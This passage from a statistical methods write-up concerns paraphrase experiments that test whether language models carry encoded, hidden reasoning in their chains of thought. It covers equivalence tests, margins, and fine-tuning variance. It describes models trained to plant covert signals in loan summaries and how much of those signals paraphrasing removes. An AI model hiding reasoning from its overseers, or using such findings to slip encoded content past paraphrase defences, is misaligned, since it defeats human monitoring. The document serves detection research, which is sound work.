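The remedy is to sample five answers from the original trace as well, average within each problem, and calculate the standard error from the 200 average differences. McNemar's test does not apply to the 1,000 rows because it requires one independent pair per problem. Resampling also works if it keeps each problem's rows together, as Chandrahas's software library does with repeated answers. Several traces of one problem, such as the 100 that Lanham and colleagues sampled, also belong in one group.

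For a fixed number of answers, it is best to draw a new paraphrase for each one. Sampling one answer after each of ten paraphrases, rather than ten answers after one, cuts the variance due to the choice of paraphrase to a tenth. But with only one answer per paraphrase, the researcher cannot tell how much of the noise comes from the paraphrases and how much from the answers. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording a question affects accuracy, has this limitation. When answers are random, its estimate of the variance due to rewording includes the variance of the answers, so it is only an upper bound. Sampling two answers per paraphrase on a subset of problems would be enough to separate the two sources.

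### The choice of paraphraser

Whether the choice of paraphraser counts as noise depends on the claim. If the claim is that rewording in general does no harm, the paraphraser is one example of many, so the analysis should include τ². It can leave τ² out if the claim is only that rewording by a particular model did no harm. If the true gap varies between paraphrasers with a standard deviation of 1 point, an experiment with one paraphraser cannot reliably detect an average gap below 2.8 points, however many problems it uses.

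There seem to be no good estimates of τ² for paraphrasers, but Messing measured a comparable quantity for models that judge other models' answers. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but require nine times as many judgements. Using five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would require 120 times as many judgements as the one-judge, one-wording design, and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

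Judging and paraphrasing are different tasks, so the percentages may not apply to paraphrasing. The risk is similar, though, because a paraphraser's habits affect every trace it rewrites. With only two or three paraphrasers, an estimate of τ² would be very rough, and reporting the gap for each paraphraser separately is more informative.

### The floor set by fine-tuning runs

If a researcher fine-tunes the same model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, the two copies will differ slightly in accuracy. The seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples. In the train-on-paraphrases design, this variation enters the gap twice, once from each arm. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and F the number of runs per arm. Even with unlimited test problems and unlimited answers, the minimum detectable effect is then

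2.802 × s × √(2/F)

If s is 1 point, the smallest detectable gap with one run per arm is 4.0 points. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 2 × 7.85 = 15.7 runs per arm, which rounds up to 16.

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 run per arm | 3 runs per arm | 16 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 4.0 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |
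| 2 points | 7.9 points | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |

The table assumes that s is known. If the researcher has to estimate it from the runs, a t-test replaces the normal approximation, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 17 runs instead of 16. The difference is larger with few runs. With three per arm, the smallest detectable gap is about 3 points instead of 2.3. With one run per arm, the researcher cannot estimate s from the experiment.

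A standard error calculated from the test problems alone does not include variation between runs. With 500 problems, ten answers to each, difficulty spread evenly as in Miller's example, and two copies that differ only by chance, the minimum detectable effect appears to be 2.3 points. Including a run standard deviation of 1 point raises it to 4.6. With 5,000 problems, the minimum calculated without run variation drops to 0.7 points, but the minimum that includes it drops only to 4.0.

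### How much fine-tuning runs vary

Several papers from 2026 give standard deviations between runs, nearly always from three seeds:

- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) comes closest to the paraphrase design. It fine-tuned a base model with 14 billion parameters on 20,480 long mathematical reasoning traces. After eight passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on MATH-500, 0.8 on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and 1.7 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. After one pass, it was 1.0, 2.5 and 2.0 points.
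- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports about 0.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a model of the same size.
- *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports 0.1 to 0.55 points for an average over several reasoning benchmarks.
- *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports 0.9 to 1.6 points on four tasks for a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters.
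- *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of AI agents, mostly found less than 0.6 points, but up to 1.94 on AQuA.

A training run can also score far below otherwise identical runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method that they had measured from single runs. With that much variation, an experiment with one run per arm could not reliably detect a gap below 17 points.

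Three runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. By the same calculation, a reported standard deviation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 1.9. The smaller figures in the list are therefore weak evidence that a single run per arm is enough.

The reported figures can also overstate s, because they include noise that more problems would remove. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, shows that equally good runs score differently on a finite test set if they make different mistakes. Jordan subtracts the variance that independent mistakes would produce to estimate the variation in true accuracy. In 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base, an older language model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the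 test set, but Jordan estimates that it was only 0.21 for true accuracy. For the larger and less stable BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. With one run per arm, the floor would be 0.8 points for BERT-base and 8.2 for BERT-large.

Small benchmarks inflate the standard deviation across seeds most. In *SD-Search* (2026), which used five seeds, it was 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125. The 1.7 points on AIME 2024 may also come mostly from answer sampling, which alone would produce 1.8 points with ten answers to each of 30 problems and an average p(1 − p) of 0.1.

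There is little sign that using the same seeds in both arms cancels variation the way using the same problems does. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a model by two reinforcement-learning methods with three matched seeds. The standard deviation within each method was about 0.3 points. If the runs were unrelated, the differences between matched runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the paper reports 0.61. Three pairs are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a researcher should not count on one.

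The choice of checkpoint is another source of variation, but it is easy to control. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the checkpoints saved during each of 75 fine-tuning runs. The best and worst checkpoints of a run differed by a median of 3.5 points. Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation problems gave no clear improvement over keeping the last one. In a paraphrase experiment, picking each arm's best checkpoint by its test score could create or hide a gap of a point or more, so the researcher should decide before training to use the final checkpoint in both arms.

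## Confidence intervals and equivalence tests for a claim of no difference

A non-significant test does not show that two accuracies are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which examines claims that a compressed model is as accurate as the original, reports an extreme case. On 198 questions, one compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. The measured gap was zero, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1. But the 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about −8 to 8 points, so the true gap could be large in either direction.

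*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A researcher can show only that the difference is probably smaller than the equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

Researchers often skip this step. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

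### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 1,500 problems once with the original trace and once with a paraphrased one. The results are invented.

| | Correct with paraphrased trace | Wrong with paraphrased trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with original trace | 1,120 | 80 |
| Wrong with original trace | 60 | 240 |

Accuracy falls by 1.3 points (20/1,500), from 80.0% to 78.7%. McNemar's statistic is 20/√140 = 1.69 (p ≈ 0.09), so the drop is not significant at the 5% level.

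The paired standard error is 0.79 points. It gives three ways to state the uncertainty:

- The 95% interval is 1.33 ± 1.960 × 0.79, or −0.2 to 2.9 points.
- The 90% interval is 1.33 ± 1.645 × 0.79, or 0.04 to 2.6 points.
- The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.33 + 1.645 × 0.79, or 2.6 points. It allows the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so it equals the upper end of the 90% interval.

The data therefore support the claim that paraphrasing causes a drop of less than 3 points, but not that the drop is less than 2. They only weakly support the claim of no drop. A researcher who had planned a one-sided test would have got a p-value of 0.046 and reported a significant drop.

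These limits account only for noise from the choice of problems and the sampling of answers. If each condition had used its own fine-tuned copy of a model, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error would rise to 1.06 points and the upper limit to 3.1, so even the 3-point claim would fail.

### Power calculated after the experiment

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the power of the test as if the measured gap were the true one. In the example, this "observed power" is 39%. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment. They object, as Card and colleagues do, that observed power only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values correspond to lower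 observed power, whether or not the experiment was large enough.

A subtler mistake is to treat the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true gap, even though it does not depend on the measured gap. In the example, the minimum detectable effect is 2.2 points, but the one-sided upper limit is 2.6 points because the measured gap was above zero. Hoenig and Heisey give a starker case, in which an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 just misses significance. The test had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, yet the 95% interval includes 4.

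Reasoning from power can even lead to the opposite of the conclusion the evidence supports. Suppose a second experiment also measures a gap of 1.3 points on 1,500 problems, but with 300 discordant problems instead of 140.

| Discordant problems | p-value | Minimum detectable effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.09 | 2.2 points | −0.2 to 2.9 points |
| 300 | 0.25 | 3.2 points | −0.9 to 3.6 points |

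The experiment with 140 discordant problems had the lower p-value, so its result is stronger evidence against a true gap of zero. But it also had more power, so by this reasoning its non-significant result is better evidence for a gap of zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the power approach paradox. The confidence intervals show that the more precise experiment makes both a very large drop and a gap of zero less plausible.

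The same reasoning sets a stricter limit on the measured gap in larger experiments. If "no difference" requires adequate power and a non-significant result, the gap must be below about 1.5 points with 1,500 problems, but below 0.5 with 15,000. A measured gap of 0.6 points on 15,000 problems would fail, although its 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.1 points excludes a 2-point drop far more firmly than the smaller experiment could.

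Not everyone rejects all power calculations made after the data are collected. The Replication Index blog post *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey against every use of observed effect sizes. This objection is fair. Calculating power for a gap chosen on grounds other than the observed effect is a sound way to judge a design. Power can also guide a study in progress. Arcuschin and colleagues stopped testing a possible bias when its chance of reaching significance, given the effect so far, fell below 1%. They did this to save computing time, not to argue that the bias was absent.

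### The non-inferiority test

An ordinary test assumes that paraphrasing does no harm and looks for evidence that it does. A non-inferiority test reverses this. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least δ, and the researcher has to find evidence against it. The test statistic is

z = (δ − measured gap) / standard error

If z exceeds 1.645, the researcher can reject a drop of δ or more at the 5% level. In the example, the test passes with a margin of 3 points (z = 2.11, p = 0.017) but fails with a margin of 2 points (z = 0.85, p = 0.20). The test passes exactly when the one-sided 95% upper limit for the drop is below the margin.

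The method is common in medicine, sometimes with data of the same form. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neurologists assess each stroke patient both in person and by video on the same day. Each assessment is either correct or incorrect, and the study tests whether video is worse by more than a set margin.

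### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test also rules out a large rise. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), runs one test against a drop of δ or more and another against a rise of δ or more, each at the 5% level. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

The equivalence test is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail. The overall error rate is still at most 5%, because the true gap cannot be both a large drop and a large rise. In the example, the 90% interval of 0.04 to 2.6 points lies within ±3 points but not within ±2, so the results are the same as for the non-inferiority test.

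A non-inferiority test is appropriate when only a drop in accuracy would be a concern. If encoded reasoning helps a model, accuracy should fall when a paraphrase removes it, so a rise is not a sign of that loss. The two-sided test is appropriate for the broader claim that rewording makes no difference to accuracy. A large rise still deserves attention, because a paraphraser that corrects mistakes could hide the loss of encoded reasoning. Researchers should choose between the tests before they see whether accuracy rose or fell.

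Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives the four outcomes that Lakens describes. The table illustrates them with invented numbers and a margin of 2 points. The last row is the worked example.

| Measured gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 1.3 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 0.8 points | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Equivalent, but with a real drop |
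| 2.5 points | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.9 to 4.1 | A real drop, equivalence not shown |
| 1.3 points | 0.04 to 2.6 | −0.2 to 2.9 | Undetermined |

Undetermined results are common. Singh analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, using an equivalence margin of 2 points. Among 1,398 comparisons of models mostly from 2023, 5% showed equivalence, 27% showed a significant difference, and 69% showed neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer models, 78% showed neither. Reporting only "no significant difference" groups these undetermined results with those that show equivalence.

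### How many problems an equivalence claim needs

With no true gap, the number of problems for 80% power follows from the same reasoning as the sample-size formula for detecting a drop:

- Non-inferiority: n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × ψ/δ² = 6.18 ψ/δ²
- Equivalence: n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × ψ/δ² = 8.56 ψ/δ²

The equivalence formula has the larger constant because the test can fail in two ways, with a measured gap that is too high or too low. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, each can have only 10%. At a discordance rate of 10%, the formulas give:

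| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 8,560 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 3 points | 690 | 950 |
| 5 points | 250 | 340 |

Singh gives similar planning figures for eleven groups of benchmarks, based on the discordance rates of compressed models. For a 2-point margin, the required number of questions ranges from 519 for MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, to more than 2,000 for MMLU. But Singh's formula uses 0.842 where Lakens's uses 1.282, so these sample sizes give 80% power only for the one-sided test. For the two-sided test that Singh describes, power would be about 60% by the normal approximation.

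All these figures assume that paraphrasing does not lower accuracy. If it lowers accuracy slightly, the researcher must replace δ in the formula with δ minus the true gap. With a margin of 2 points and a true gap of 1 point, a non-inferiority test needs about 6,180 problems instead of 1,550. The required number of problems grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.

The worked example shows that a well-planned test can still fail. With 1,500 problems and a discordance rate of 9.3%, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin has about 81% power if there is no true gap. The test would have passed if the 140 discordant problems had split 75 to 65 or better. They split 80 to 60, which happens fairly often by chance, so the failure does not prove that the true drop exceeds 2 points.

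A claim about several tasks requires more problems per task than a claim about one. To show that accuracy falls by less than 2 points on each of eight tasks, all eight tests must pass. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance that all eight pass is only 17%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,200 problems per task under the normal approximation, roughly twice as many as a single task needs for 80% power.

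### A margin in percentage points

The simplest margin is a fixed number of points. It is easy to compare between studies, but it can be strict on one task and meaningless on another. For the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, a 2-point margin is about 13% of the 15-point uplift from reasoning on the algebra problems. On the easier science questions, it is more than the whole uplift, so the test could pass even if paraphrasing removed all of it.

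A researcher can also pass an equivalence test with a fixed margin by adding easy problems, which shrink the measured gap. If the worked example included another 1,500 problems, all solved under both conditions, the gap would halve to 0.7 points and the upper confidence limit would fall to 1.3. The experiment had failed to rule out a 2-point drop, but it would now appear to rule one out.

Some published margins are very wide. *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of ±10 points to compare models' accuracy on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. All 12 models passed, including four with significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A margin this wide may be reasonable for checking that two versions of a benchmark are similarly difficult, but in a paraphrase experiment on the algebra problems it would mean treating a loss of almost a third of the uplift as no difference.

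An equivalence margin has to be smaller than the effect it is meant to exclude. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of extended reasoning, used a margin of 5 points, which was also the smallest effect that would have counted in favour of a rival explanation. The paper acknowledges that passing the test is therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold.

Rules based on the standard deviation of the scores are even worse for right-or-wrong answers. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a common rule that treats half a standard deviation as the smallest difference that matters, but uses a stricter margin for its own listener ratings. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong score is 40 points, so the half-deviation rule would allow a drop of 20 points.

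### A share of the uplift

A margin can instead be a share of the uplift, say 10%. With an uplift of 15 points, the margin is 1.5 points, and a non-inferiority test needs about 2,750 problems at a discordance rate of 10%. Adding easy problems doesn't make this margin easier to meet, because problems that the model solves without reasoning shrink the uplift and the gap in the same proportion. A relative margin also makes the claim easier to interpret. In the worked example, with a 15-point uplift, the upper limit of 2.6 points means that paraphrasing removed less than about 18% of the benefit of reasoning.

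The weak point of setting the margin as a percentage of the chain-of-thought uplift is the accuracy measured without a chain of thought. A model trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when made to answer immediately. If this raised the apparent uplift from 15 to 40 points, a 10% margin would grow from 1.5 to 4 points with no change in the paraphrase experiment.

A paper can also understate the share by rounding it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a 5-point margin for comparing its best-performing models by noting that these models differed from another group by 30 to 48 points. It called 5 points an order of magnitude smaller, but 5 points is a sixth of the 30-point difference.

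Because the uplift is an estimate with its own error, the researcher should include it in the test. Let x₁ be 1 if the model solves a problem with the original trace and 0 if not, and let x₂ and x₀ be the same for the paraphrased trace and for no trace. For a share f, each problem's score is

x₁ − x₂ − f(x₁ − x₀)

The average score is the gap minus the allowed share of the uplift. The test passes if the one-sided upper confidence limit for this average is below zero.

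### A margin based on a hidden channel

The most relevant margin is based on the kind of encoded reasoning that would be worrying. In medicine, margins are often based on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel slightly better once the score changes by 9 millimetres. In paraphrase experiments, the margin would correspond to how far accuracy would fall if a hidden channel of a given usefulness were removed.

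Suppose the concern is a model that relies on encoded reasoning for 2% of problems, and that removing this reasoning would lower its success rate on those problems from 100% to 25%, which is chance with four options. The overall accuracy gap would be 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points. If the paraphrase removed only half of the accuracy supplied by the encoded reasoning, the gap would be 0.75 points. A non-inferiority test with a 0.75-point margin needs about 11,000 problems at a discordance rate of 10%.

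Each step involves an assumption that a researcher could adjust until the margin matched the available data. If the researcher assumes that the model uses its code on 8% of problems and that the paraphrase removes all of it, the margin is 6 points, and about 170 problems are enough. Such an experiment would provide very little evidence about a code that the model uses less often. If the researcher states the assumptions, readers can substitute their own.

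### Fixing the margin in advance

If nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can test reliably. This at least makes a study's weakness visible. With 200 problems and a discordance rate of 10%, the margin for a non-inferiority test would be 5.6 points, and readers could see that the study provides no evidence about smaller drops. But the margin then depends on the researcher's budget, so a larger drop counts as no difference when there is less data. Lakens accepts that a test using such a margin cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

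The easiest way to abuse an equivalence test is to choose the margin after seeing the result. In the worked example, a researcher who sees an upper limit of 2.6 points and then announces a margin of 3 is certain to pass. Even a small change in the margin can greatly change the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text through their components. Widening the margin on the models' prediction loss from 0.02 to 0.03 raised the number of equivalent pairs from 5 of 10 to all 10.

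Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. A measured difference is easy to mistake for a margin, and Singh at first did so, using the largest difference each source reported as its margin and publishing a count of four claims that rested on too few questions. After Singh switched to a uniform 2-point margin, only one of the 11 claims with enough information to assess had too few questions.

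Publishing the margin before the experiment prevents this. Reporting several margins also helps. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports margins of 3, 5 and 7 points on a 100-point quality scale. Reporting the upper limit is even more useful, because readers can compare it with whatever margin they think is right.

Whatever the margin, an equivalence test can succeed because the experiment could not have found an effect. A paraphraser that changes almost nothing will leave accuracy almost unchanged, so a poor paraphraser makes equivalence easier to show, whereas in an ordinary test it makes the significant result that the researcher wants harder to get. Researchers can guard against this by including a comparison with a known difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a routing method that performed clearly differently from the others and confirmed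 that its measurements detected the difference.

### Intervals when few problems flip

The intervals so far are Wald intervals, which take the measured gap plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. They work well with 140 discordant problems but badly with only a few. If there are none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the experiment had proved the two conditions identical.

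*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten methods on paired data with 10 to 100 pairs. The 95% Wald intervals contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst cases. More pairs do not solve the problem if few are discordant. With 1,000 to 100,000 pairs but at most about 50 expected to be discordant, Wald coverage still fell to 40% in the worst case. One of the better methods, which combines separate intervals for the two accuracies, averaged 97% coverage in the smaller samples and never fell below 90%.

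Another good choice is Tango's interval, which Hengelbrock and colleagues describe together with a matching non-inferiority test by Nam. The interval contains every value of the true gap that a test would not reject when the standard error is calculated as if that value were correct. With a margin of zero, Nam's test is the same as McNemar's.

The choice of interval method can change a conclusion. Suppose three of 300 problems flip from right to wrong and none flip the other way, so the measured gap is 1 point. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.9 points by the Wald method and 2.5 by Tango's (calculated from the two formulas). With a 2-point margin, someone using the Wald interval would wrongly conclude that the experiment had enough data. In the worked example with 1,500 problems, the two limits differ by only 0.02 points.

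### The rule of three

When an event has not happened in n independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That probability is 5% when np is about 3.

If a paraphrase causes no right-to-wrong flips in 300 problems, the true rate of such flips could still be as high as 1%. The accuracy gap could be as large as 1 point, because it is the rate of right-to-wrong flips minus the rate of wrong-to-right ones. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 problems without a flip. A two-sided 95% interval has slightly wider limits, about 3.7/n for n problems. For 54 pairs with no flips, Newcombe gives exact limits of ±6.6 points.

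Only problems that the model solved with the original trace can flip from right to wrong. If it solved 240 of the 300, the limit for those problems is 3/240, or 1.25%. This limit matters if the researcher wants to know how often a paraphrase makes a correct answer wrong.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true gap before the data, and updates it with the results. It can directly give the probability that the drop is below 2 points. In the worked example, that probability is 80% if every gap was equally plausible beforehand, and 97% if the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. With the second prior, the experiment seems to support a claim that the non-inferiority test did not support, because that prior already made large drops unlikely.

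Another Bayesian measure, the Bayes factor, is the ratio of the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it can provide evidence for a gap of exactly zero over a nonzero gap, but the researcher must specify which gap sizes are likely if a gap exists. The table compares the two hypotheses for the worked example, using the normal approximation and assuming that the size of any gap follows a normal distribution centred on zero.

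| Standard deviation of the gap, if there is one | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 to 1 in favour of a gap |
| 2 points | 1.3 to 1 in favour of a gap |
| 5 points | 1.6 to 1 in favour of no gap |
| 10 points | 3.1 to 1 in favour of no gap |

A prior that gives large gaps a high probability fits a measured gap of 1.3 points poorly, so the comparison favours zero. Someone who wanted to report evidence of no effect could choose a wide prior, just as they could choose a wide margin. Bayes factors can also test equivalence or non-inferiority with a margin, and *baymedr*, a software package for medical trials, calculates them. According to its documentation, setting the margin is a matter for experts in the field, not a statistical question.

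## How much hidden content a paraphrase removes, and what else it changes

An upper limit on the accuracy gap limits the combined effect of everything a paraphrase does to a trace. The paraphrase may erase only part of a hidden code, and it may also garble some of the visible reasoning or correct a mistake in it. A researcher has to estimate these effects separately to learn about encoded reasoning from the gap.

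### The parts of the gap

Let E be the accuracy supplied by encoded reasoning, meaning how many points accuracy would fall if all the encoded reasoning disappeared and nothing else changed. The removal fraction, r, is the share of E that the paraphrase destroys. The gap is then

Δ = r × E + harm − help

Harm is accuracy lost for reasons unrelated to encoded reasoning, such as a miscopied number. Help is accuracy gained because the paraphraser improves the trace. The cases in the table are invented, and all values except r are in percentage points.

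| Case | E | r | Harm | Help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoded reasoning | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost nothing removed | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Effects cancel | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harm only | 0 | any | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An experiment of ordinary size would probably find no significant gap in any of the first three cases, even though E ranges from 0 to 10 points across them. With enough problems, the last case would look like evidence of encoded reasoning.

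A paraphraser can also bring r close to zero by translating a code into plain words. Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model to do this with coin-flip traces that another model had written in code words. They rewarded rewordings that were as useful to an outside reader as to the model that wrote the trace, and penalised those that changed that model's answer. The reworded traces were much more useful to the outside reader and stayed useful to the model that wrote the originals. An experiment with this paraphraser would find almost no gap, even though the code words in the original traces hid the reasoning.

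In the reword-and-continue design, r also depends on how often the rewording happens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that infrequent paraphrasing can destroy hidden intermediate steps but keep their result if the model has already stated it openly.

### Roger's five-times argument

Fabien Roger, the Anthropic researcher who proposed the train-on-paraphrases design in 2025, suggested a rough lower limit for r. He had used one Claude model to paraphrase another's mathematical reasoning, which standardised much of the style, while random sampling varied the rest. He said he would be very surprised if this had broken less than about 20% of any link between the style of the text and the reasoning that followed.

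If r is at least 0.2 and the help does not exceed the harm, then

E ≤ Δ/0.2 = 5Δ

Roger estimated that the hidden contribution in his experiment was at most about 7 points, compared with an uplift of more than 50. He also said that a gap of about 5 points on a future model would worry him a lot. Five times that gap would be 25 points, or half of a 50-point uplift.

A paraphrase can change the style of every sentence and still remove none of the hidden content. If the choice between bulleted and numbered lists carried hidden information, and the paraphrase swapped the two, a model trained on the result could learn the reversed code. Standardising every list to one kind, or choosing the kind at random, would remove that information.

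The argument must use the upper confidence limit for the gap as well as the measured gap. In the worked example with 1,500 problems, the measured gap was 1.3 points and the one-sided upper limit was 2.6. Multiplying both by five gives an estimate of about 7 points and a limit of about 13. With an uplift of 15 points, the experiment could not rule out that encoded reasoning supplied most of the benefit.

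A paraphrase that breaks 20% of the links can remove much more or much less than 20% of the accuracy. Suppose a solution depends on ten hidden values and the paraphrase has an independent 20% chance of erasing each one. It would erase at least one value in 89% of solutions, so r could be far above 0.2. But if the model can easily recompute the missing values, it may lose no accuracy.

Roger's caveat is that reasoning may have diminishing returns. A small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the uplift, so a small share of the uplift could come from a large share of the reasoning. Suppose the first fifth of a model's reasoning supplies 43 points of a 50-point uplift, and the other four fifths supply 7. If those four fifths were encoded, most of the reasoning would be hidden, but it would contribute only 7 points. Roger was unsure how much this weakened his argument, because he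 cared most about whether a model could reason without revealing anything about the subject of its reasoning.

### Testing the 20% premise

Anwar and colleagues measured how much of a known signal a paraphrase removes. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject applications from the summaries alone. In this artificial task, nationality determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. They planted six different signals, each in a separate model, and every model decided correctly on all the original summaries.

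They then had the base model paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each signal, using two prompts. One was Roger's prompt, adapted for non-mathematical text. The other was more aggressive and told the paraphraser to disrupt any hidden signal. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each prompt removed, calculated from the reported accuracies with chance at 50%.

| Planted signal | Prompt adapted from Roger | Aggressive prompt |
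|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 78% |
| 2 | 8% | 52% |
| 3 | 32% | more than 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 96% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

With the prompt adapted from Roger's, four of the six signals lost less than 20%. The same four lose less than 20% if the baseline is the 70% accuracy available from the finances instead of chance. For the signal that lost 8%, the multiplier would be 12.5 instead of 5, and for a signal that loses nothing, E has no limit. Roger acknowledges that some hidden content survives paraphrase, though he guessed in 2025 that the models of the time contained little of it.

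These results show that the 20% premise can fail, but not that it failed in Roger's experiment. Anwar and colleagues point out that they taught their models the signals from explicit examples, and that a code arising in reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. Mathematical traces may also offer fewer places to hide information than loan summaries do. In 2023, Roger and Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* that paraphrasing was effective against every scheme they tried. The fraction removed depends on both the signal and the paraphraser, so no single value fits all experiments.

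The share of the signal that a paraphrase removes can also depend on whether a model continues from the paraphrased text or is trained on it. The aggressive prompt lowered accuracy on the third signal to 38%, well below chance, so the model often decoded the signal as its opposite. A model that continued from such text would be misled, but one trained on it could learn the reversed meaning and reach about 62% accuracy. For that model, the paraphrase would have removed about three quarters of the signal.

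### The cost in sample size

The number of problems needed to detect a hidden contribution follows from putting r × E in place of the gap in the sample-size formula:

n ≈ 7.85 ψ/(rE)²

Because the removal fraction r is squared, halving it quadruples the number of problems needed. The table assumes a hidden contribution of 5 points, a discordance rate of 10%, and harm and help that cancel out. The last column uses the non-inferiority formula and assumes no true gap.

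| Removal fraction | Gap | Problems to detect it | Problems to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 314 | 247 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 1,256 | 989 |
| 0.2 | 1 point | 7,850 | 6,180 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 31,400 | 24,720 |

An experiment with 500 problems would therefore be large enough if the paraphrase removed all the hidden content, but much too small if it removed only the fraction Roger assumed.

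A low removal fraction also magnifies the noise from fine-tuning. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an experiment with one run per arm cannot reliably detect a gap below 2 points, even with unlimited problems. At r = 0.2, the hidden content would have to contribute at least 10 points of accuracy to produce a gap that large.

Errors in estimating the harm grow in the same way. If a researcher overestimates the harm by 1 point and subtracts it from the gap, the estimate of E will be 5 points too low at r = 0.2.

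### Harm from the rewording itself

In an exploratory experiment on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks so that he could paraphrase each paragraph as the model wrote it. This request lowered accuracy by 7 points even without any paraphrasing.

If he had compared ordinary traces with paraphrased blocks, those 7 points would have looked like an effect of the paraphrase. The five-times rule would then have allowed for a hidden contribution of 35 points, even if the model had encoded nothing.

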